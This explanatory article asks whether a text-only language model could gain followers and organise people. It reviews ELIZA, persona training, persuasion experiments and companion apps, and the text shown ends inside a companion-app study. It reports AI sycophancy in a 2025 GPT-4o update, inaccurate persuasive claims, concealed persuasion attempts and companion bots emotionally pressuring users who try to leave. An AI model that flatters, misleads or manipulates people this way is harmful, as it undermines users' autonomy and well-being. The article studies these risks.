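# Can a text-only language model organise people and win loyal followers?

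## What the question asks and how to judge an answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Companies turn these models into chatbots, which hold conversations by replying to the messages a person types. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companion apps such as Replika offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner.

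One question about AI risk is whether a text-only model, which reaches people only through written words, could win loyal followers and get them to act together. Relevant evidence includes experiments since 2023 on how far a written conversation with a model can shift a person's opinion. Over the same period, users have also mourned chatbots, petitioned companies to keep them running and attended events that AI systems helped to plan.

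The answer depends on what counts as success. Changing someone's mind about a single claim is much easier than getting fifty strangers to come to a park on a Saturday, and evidence that a model can do the first is not evidence that it can do the second.

### ELIZA

The oldest evidence comes from a program far simpler than any language model. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that a person typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer. The program scanned the sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one and applied a rule attached to it. One rule looked for "you" followed later by "me", took the words in between and put them into a stock phrase, turning "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword,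 the program printed an empty remark or went back to something the person had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, turning a patient's statements into questions. He chose a therapist because if one answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. From anyone else, it would sound ignorant. The patient also credits the listener with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum thought helped the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood". Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA as a whole was a more sophisticated platform than its reputation suggests, but it became famous for how people reacted to the imitation therapist.

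Weizenbaum told that story first-hand in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He first presented this as a sign of technical success, because the program had kept up an illusion of understanding, but by 1976 he saw it as a warning. In his book of that year, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

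The story is weak evidence. Its only witness built the program, and nobody has established the name of the secretary, its only subject. The Eliza Archaeology project also found several versions of Weizenbaum's famous printed dialogue with an unhappy young woman, whom later writers have often taken for the secretary, and signs that someone tidied it for publication. Weizenbaum told new users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse once they stopped pretending. The secretary may also have just been shy about typing something private in front of her boss. Still, she knew she was talking to a program and wanted privacy after only a few typed lines.

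The word "delusional" may therefore be wrong. *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, an essay in the technology newsletter The Convivial Society, suggests that lonely people find it hard to resist the illusion that someone is listening to them with care. If so, a person can know exactly what a chatbot is and still become attached to it, and correcting false beliefs would not be enough to prevent attachment.

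### How a present-day chatbot gets a character, a memory and tools

ELIZA began as a laboratory experiment, when such research was done mostly in universities. *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (Figueroa-Torres, 2025) describes chatbots as objects of research, commercial tools and partners in intimate life. Today's systems are all three at once. They also get their manner from training, whereas Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand.

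That training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in news articles, computer code, forum threads and other writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this teaches it to imitate the many characters, real and invented, who appear in such writing. Developers can then lay out a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model write the assistant's lines. Post-training refines how this assistant behaves. The resulting stable character, with its name and manner, is the chatbot's persona. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a shorter account of the same theory, also called *The persona selection model*. It compares the persona to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss although he is not real. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of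 how assistants behave, but less sure whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no character, or whether the theory will still fit as companies do more post-training.

A user can ask for a different character in the prompt, such as a burnt-out employee. Developers who want a model to have a particular character by default use character training, the part of post-training that changes the model itself to shape its personality. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so there is little independent evidence on how companies make a persona likeable.

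More is public about post-training in general, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The model first learns from a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. It then writes its own answers to many prompts, and each answer gets a score from a mixture of reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

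A badly weighted mixture of reward signals can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it three days later. If the company's tentative diagnosis is right, a model can pick up habits that please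 people without anyone intending to make it ingratiating.

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the application around it stores something. ChatGPT at first kept short notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended its memory to all past conversations for users who had not opted out. The system now selects what to keep from old chats in the background, a method OpenAI calls dreaming. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and may later get a lunch suggestion that reflects it. The same mechanism can bring up a divorce or a sick parent, and a persona that does so will seem more like an acquaintance than a service. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that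 this happens broadly.

A chatbot, with or without memory, answers and then waits for the next message, while an agent keeps working towards a goal. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this wording: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and the tools are things like a web browser or an email account, which the model operates by writing commands. In a diagram by Solomon Hykes, which Willison (2025) had posted that June, the model takes an action, gets the result back as feedback, and repeats the cycle until it stops. A chatbot can draft a picnic invitation, but an agent with an email account can also send it, read the replies, move the date if half the guests decline, and write again. An agent can therefore reach people who never opened a chat with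 it.

### What a text-only model lacks

"Physical integration" with the world can mean three things, and people arguing about chatbots can easily switch between them. It can mean a body, such as a robot that knocks on doors or stands in a crowd. It can mean a voice or a face. Weizenbaum noted in 1967 that typed messages convey less than conversation in person, because the reader gets no gestures, intonations or pauses. It can also mean tools and money for acting outside the conversation, such as a mail account, a social media profile or funds to pay someone.

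Fewer systems are strictly "text-only" than one might expect, even among those without a body. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT mostly replies in writing to the person who asked, but it also offers spoken conversation. Companion apps usually show a face on the screen and often add a voice. An agent may have neither face nor voice and still control an email account or a budget. GPT-4o, whose users later campaigned to keep it, could speak, so their devotion is evidence about written words only to the extent that they typed and read.

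A human intermediary is someone who supplies the body, money, account or audience that a model lacks. A case that involves intermediaries can still count as evidence of persuasion, because a persuasive model would have to recruit such people. But it matters how they came to help. A developer who opened the account and paid the bills before the model had written anything was not persuaded by its writing.

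### Four outcomes, and what would show them

A changed belief is the easiest outcome to test. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk with the model, and ask again. A comparison group, chosen at random, talks about something unrelated. The difference between the groups is the model's effect, and a difference that lasts for weeks matters more than one measured right after the chat.

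Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a model or persona. People show it by seeking the persona out and by their distress when it changes or disappears. Hours of use prove little, since an accountant can spend all day in a spreadsheet without being attached to it. The story of Weizenbaum's secretary shows at most one of these two signs. She wanted to be alone with the program, but Weizenbaum did not report whether she came back to it or minded when she could not.

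Loyalty means continuing to support a model or persona when alternatives are available, despite having to give up money or time, quarrel with a friend or face public ridicule. Paying for a chatbot because nothing else does the job doesn't show loyalty. Better evidence would be a user who turns down a free or more capable replacement, or who goes on defending the persona for months. A following is a group of people who identify with the same model or persona and act on its behalf.

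Joint action, in which several people do their separate parts towards one goal at an agreed time, is the hardest to bring about. To establish it, an investigator needs to know who came, what they did, who had asked them, and whether they would have done it anyway. Randomised trials are hard to run on a movement, so most of the evidence has to come from individual cases. Striking cases get reported, while invitations that nobody answered usually don't, so a collection of known cases will make success look more common than it is.

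People can skip steps in this order. A stranger hired for an afternoon can take part in a joint action without believing anything new or feeling any attachment.

### Who did the organising

Organising means getting several people to act together by deciding on the goal, who does what and when. A crowd may gather because of a model without the model having organised it.

Suppose a landlord gives notice to a neighbourhood bakery. The baker is away on holiday and knows nothing about it, but his regular customers collect signatures and thirty of them stand outside the landlord's office. He is the object of their action, because they are fond of him and act for his sake, but he leads nobody. If he comes home and writes the leaflet they hand out, he is also the author of their texts. If he tells one customer that she ought to ring her councillor, and she does, he has prompted one person's act.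 He becomes the organiser only if he calls the meeting, decides what to demand, assigns tasks to the neighbours and sets the time of the protest.

A language model can be the object of a campaign, an author, a prompter or an organiser. Users who petitioned OpenAI to keep GPT-4o made it the object of their campaign, and any who had it draft their posts also made it an author. A chatbot whose replies encourage one user to confront a relative is a prompter. An agent that emails volunteers a place, a date and a task comes closest to an organiser, and agents have arranged public events in roughly this way, with human help.

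We can tell the roles apart in a real case by asking what would have happened without the model's messages. If the same people would have met on the same day with the same demand, the model organised nothing, however much they cared about the model. We also need to check the agent's instructions. If a developer told it to hold an event, the aim came from the developer, and the model at most decided who would do what and set the time.

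## Persuasion experiments: what one written conversation can change

Researchers have tested belief change more thoroughly than attachment, loyalty or joint action, because testing it requires only a survey platform and access to a model. In studies since 2024, tens of thousands of people have had short written conversations with models instructed to change their minds. More recently, researchers have also counted signatures on real petitions and money given to charity, which are closer to what an organiser would want.

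### How a persuasion trial works

Most of these trials use the before-and-after comparison outlined earlier, and people usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The model argues for the statement in the persuasive chat and discusses something neutral, such as recycling, in the control chat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 45. After the persuasive chat the average is 57, and after the control chat it is 47. The controls moved two points without any persuasion, so the effect of the persuasive chat is 57 − 47 = 10 percentage points. In practice, researchers use a statistical model that predicts each person's second answer from their first answer, the issue and their group. This prevents a group from looking persuaded merely because it started out more favourable.

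An effect of ten points on such a scale can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. For petitions, ten points means ten more signatures for every hundred people. When people can give away part of a £1 bonus, it means they give ten pence more on average.

### Conspiracy theories, elections and policy

An early and much-cited trial, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested beliefs that have a reputation for being immovable. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, then argued against both for three rounds, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

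The journal *Science*, which published the trial, later warned readers about the data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello replied that none of the conclusions would change. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not an author, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The 20% reduction and its persistence both hold in the corrected data.

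Debunking may be an easy case because the facts favour the model, whereas in an election neither side has all the facts in its favour. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials around the 2024 presidential election in the United States, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the three national elections, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, supporters of Donald Trump and of Kamala Harris each moved towards the opposing candidate when the model argued for that candidate. The shifts were larger than video advertisements usually produce. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, although the conversations had lasted only three to five rounds.

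*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, which covered policy. In these trials, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements. The best-performing model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with controls who had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and talking with the model added another 2.9. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

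### Against debaters and canvassers

A shift of 12 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same chat window. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the University of Oxford compared the two. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included debaters and canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

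| Persuader | Number taking part | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 points |

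In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also reread their old conversations, see how much each had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

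The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The chat interface may also have slowed the humans more than ordinary messaging would, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experienced salespeople or politicians might have done better than the people they tested.

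The effects also mostly faded. In September 2026 the team asked 2,782 of the participants the same questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The models' remaining lead of 1.5 points over the humans is real but small.

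### What makes a model persuasive

Both teams led by Hackenburg trace persuasion to the number of factual claims that a model fits into a conversation. *Levers* tested several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

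The contest with human experts showed the same pattern. Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants also rated the slowed models' arguments as weaker and reported learning less, while their ratings for feeling understood fell only about half as much. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because slowing a model down changes the length and rhythm of the conversation as well as its content. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether every claim adds something, whether a longer list is more likely to contain one that suits a particular reader, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

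The conspiracy research also suggests that people are persuaded by the content of the conversations. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the debunking conversations in several ways, and the effect held up under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar effect even when people perceive the AI as human, so persuasion does not seem to require special trust in machines.

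Personalisation, which many people feared most, did little. *Levers* gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. These trials only tested adapting arguments on one political question within one conversation. They did not include a chatbot that had talked with someone for a year, which would have far more information about that person to use.

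Bigger models were only moderately more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training computation went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which differed only in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart.

The team also tried training models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them to imitate successful conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive. In a second method, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one that a separate model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but much less to that of the leading commercial models. It made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as an earlier version of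 GPT-4o. So a group without the money to train a large model could still build a persuasive one.

Some of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in the *Levers* experiments as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. *Levers* estimates that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and models that argued for right-wing candidates made more of them.

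The falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. When the *Levers* team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Levers* and the election papers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models can also persuade with accurate claims. In the conspiracy trial, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. But in the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to.

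### From opinions to signatures and donations

None of these results shows that people will act. The conspiracy trial measured what people intended to do, and the researchers now analyse intentions to protest in only part of their second experiment. Lin and colleagues measured candidate preferences and voting intentions, but people who say they will vote may not. Petitions and donations are easier to observe, because people can sign or donate during the study.

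In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of mother pigs. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in all. The researchers told the model to get each person to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the control group discussed a neutral topic. To sign afterwards, people had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaign group and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

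Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used different persuasion strategies, a partly different set of models and some new petitions, so the larger effect is not evidence that models became more persuasive between September 2025 and March 2026. The team also reviewed earlier randomised studies and found that other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, often had no larger effect on petition signing. Those studies varied widely, and none of them tested a conversation with an AI.

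In the first experiment, people could also support the group behind the petition in other ways. Participants who had talked with a persuasive model gave it eight pence more on average from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with the group when they could send it to another charity instead. The chat had less effect on a duller task, in which people could earn money for the group by clicking on the screen up to a hundred times. It added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the team left out one petition, about child poverty.

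#### Did changed opinions lead to action?

The team then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

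Each comparison uses the averages of a few groups, so it cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. A moderate relation could also have gone unnoticed, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing were all fairly similar. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that a method's success in changing opinions is a poor guide to its success in getting people to act.

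Their comparison of strategies is stronger evidence, because they assigned the strategies at random. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from a shared value to an explicit promise added 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points. Every strategy worked, and the choice between them mattered little. The researchers suspect that getting people to have the conversation at all is the harder problem.

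The two effects also appeared mainly in different people. Opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. Someone who already thinks that asylum seekers should be allowed to work may need a prompt to say so publicly more than an argument. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a model could produce action by finding people who already agree, without converting anyone. Recruiting supporters for an existing cause would then be much easier than creating a new one.

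#### Asking for money

The researchers who compared models with human experts also tested fundraising. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a written conversation with either one of 18 canvassers from the firm or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

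People who talked with the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the team asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

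This result is consistent with the finding that facts are a weak way to get signatures, because the fundraising model gave facts about what a donation would do, whereas the weak strategy in the petition experiment gave facts about the problem. The comparison with canvassers covers only typed messages. A fundraiser on a doorstep also has a voice and a face, and ending that conversation is harder than closing a browser window.

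About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what participants gave this time. A short-lived effect can be enough for someone collecting signatures or donations, but it is less useful to anyone who wants lasting supporters.

### Paid participants, brief chats and willing strangers

People in these trials were paid to take part, usually about £12 an hour. Outside a survey they could ignore the message. The researchers accept this, and in the contest with experts they describe a 14-minute political conversation as hard to reproduce elsewhere. Their partial reply is that people in the *Levers* experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so they must have found the conversation at least tolerable. However, they had still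 agreed to take part in a study, and people who would refuse might react differently.

Participants in online surveys also differ from the general population. When Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, the main results barely changed. But reweighting cannot correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as an unusual willingness to argue with a chatbot.

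Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). But some of the change in opinion lasted for months, and politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to last that long. This argument is weaker for donations, because the effect on them had gone by the follow-up, and nobody has reported a follow-up of the people who signed petitions.

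Each conversation also presented only one side. Outside the laboratory, a voter hears from the other candidate, friends and the news, any of which may undo the chatbot's effect. On the other hand, people can return to the same chatbot every day, and these trials do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The paper on the contest with experts calls for research on this and warns that a model's advantage over a stranger may not extend to a persuader the audience already knows and trusts.

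None of the trials measured loyalty or joint action. In the petition trials, the model at most prompted people to sign, and each person signed separately, without needing to know that anyone else was taking part. The signers had no reason to come back to the model and were never asked to give up anything of much value. The researchers had chosen the cause, written the instructions and paid for the audience.

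## Companion chatbots: Replika and the trials of attachment

Participants in the persuasion trials met a model only once, but users of companion apps return to the same persona day after day, and many want a friend or a partner. If written conversation can produce attachment, these users should be the first to show it.

The best-documented case is Replika, which its maker, Luka, advertises as "the AI companion who cares". As De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), the app had about 2.5 million active users, and roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Basic conversation was free, and a $19.99 monthly subscription let users make the companion a partner or spouse and added features such as voice calls and virtual reality. Users could also pay to change how the companion looked, so Replika was never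 strictly text-only.

### Replika in February 2023

De Freitas and colleagues trace the trouble to 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority told Replika to stop using Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Until then, subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. After the update, a companion answered such messages with "let's change the subject".

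Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord they wrote that they were "in crisis" and described heartbreak and sexual rejection. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka responded by restoring the original companions, including erotic roleplay, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February.

Some of this was the ordinary anger of customers who had lost a feature they were paying for. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the update, and also found reactions typical of people who lose a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. In their surveys, active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

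The researchers attribute the grief to a break in what they call identity continuity, a user's sense that the companion is still the same individual. The app still worked after the update, but many users felt that the companion they knew was gone. The update had changed the companion's replies, which suggests that these users were attached to how it talked at least as much as to its face.

These findings come from devoted users. The researchers recruited the 101 participants in the survey on closeness from four Reddit forums about Replika. People who had tried the app and felt indifferent to it were unlikely to be reading those forums. De Freitas and colleagues do not claim that their samples represent the public, and forum posts cannot show what share of Replika's users grieved.

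The distress of Replika's users is clear evidence that they were attached to their companions. The evidence of loyalty is weaker, because complaining online takes little effort and subscribers had a practical reason to want the feature back. The companions were the object of people's action, in the sense set out earlier, since users wrote the posts and the company decided what to restore.

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, so its users could not go back to their original companions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Jaime Banks, who studied their reactions, found that some saw the loss as a technical disappearance or deletion, while others saw it as the death of a person, either metaphorically or literally.

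Similar distress has followed disruptions to AI companions other than Replika and Soulmate. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a study of 30 disruptions on several platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit increased immediately afterwards. That study, too, covers only people who post.

### How attachment grows

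Marita Skjuve and colleagues studied how such bonds begin by interviewing 18 Replika users for a 2021 paper and following 25 users over 12 weeks for a 2022 paper. According to Wu's summary of the interviews, it mattered to the relationship that users saw the chatbot as accepting, understanding and non-judgemental. In the longer study, relationships mostly formed gradually and broadly followed social penetration theory, a psychological account of how people grow close. In this theory, one person reveals something minor, the other takes it well, and the next disclosure is a little more private. A chatbot that accepts whatever the user types can keep this cycle going for as long as the user returns.

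Samples of 18 and 25 can show that a process occurs and what it feels like to the people in it, but they are too small to show how common it is. Neither study had a comparison group, so they also cannot show whether the chatbot caused any change in the users' lives. The 25 users differed a great deal in how much they disclosed and how the relationship developed.

A much larger set of experiments supports the part about acceptance. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked 1,894 people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant, a stranger. Most chose the AI. On average, people expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgemental. Those who chose the AI expected it to be far less judgemental than a person, while those who chose a human expected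 no difference in judgement.

In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a human or AI partner, regardless of their choice, and told them which they had. Those who chatted with a model therefore knew it was a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary had. The pairs exchanged text messages for five minutes, and the analysis covers 944 people. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had chatted with a model picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a person. Some people who had originally wanted a human also switched to an AI after chatting with a model.

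A five-minute text chat can therefore make people more willing to confide in a chatbot again, a plausible first step towards attachment. However, participants gave their answer straight after the chat, and the alternative was a stranger, whereas most people in distress would rather talk to a friend. Participants also rated the AI conversation above the human one only if they had wanted an AI, although an automated check found the model's replies equally empathetic whether or not they had.

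### Text compared with voice

If attachment depended heavily on hearing a voice, a text-only model would be at a disadvantage. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that bears directly on this. The analysis covers 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks.

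The trial had nine groups. Three used text only, three used a neutral voice and three used an expressive voice. Within each set of three, one group discussed personal topics, one discussed non-personal topics and one discussed anything they liked. Participants assigned personal or non-personal topics received a daily conversation prompt. All participants were asked to talk with the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, the researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as use that a person struggles to control.

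In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of mode or topic on these outcomes. People who spoke with the chatbot did not end up detectably more dependent on it, or more or less lonely, than people who typed. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

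The result counts against the idea that text is much weaker than voice at creating dependence, but a trial of this size could miss a small difference. The trial tested ChatGPT, a general assistant, and none of the groups saw a face. Most participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and four weeks is short compared with the relationships that Replika's users were mourning.

Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, report that 2,539 people enrolled and 1,394 completed the four weeks. The researchers excluded others for reasons such as skipping daily tasks or sending very few messages. The 981 who remained were unusually diligent, so the results may not hold for people who use a chatbot only when they feel like it.

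Shi and colleagues also found that participants became more likely to say they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, a change that the measures of loneliness and dependence had not shown. The share who said so rose from 25.4% at the start to 31.9% after four weeks, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could say yes to both.) The change came almost entirely from those who had talked about personal matters or whatever they liked. Among those with personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those with non-personal topics it barely changed.

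The shift was largest among people who shared problems and feelings and whose chatbot expressed empathy or affection. This fits the cycle of disclosure and acceptance, though people who already liked confiding in the chatbot may have prompted it to respond more warmly. After a month, most participants still said they would talk to a person.

### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of their makers gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot or just close the window. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations from two chatbot services and an earlier experiment contained a farewell. Among the longest conversations, more than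 half did.

The researchers then collected replies to 1,200 farewells, 200 in each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

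To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a prewritten goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the averages and how often each tactic appeared among the apps' manipulative replies, some of which combined several tactics.

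| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent after the reply | Messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
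| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

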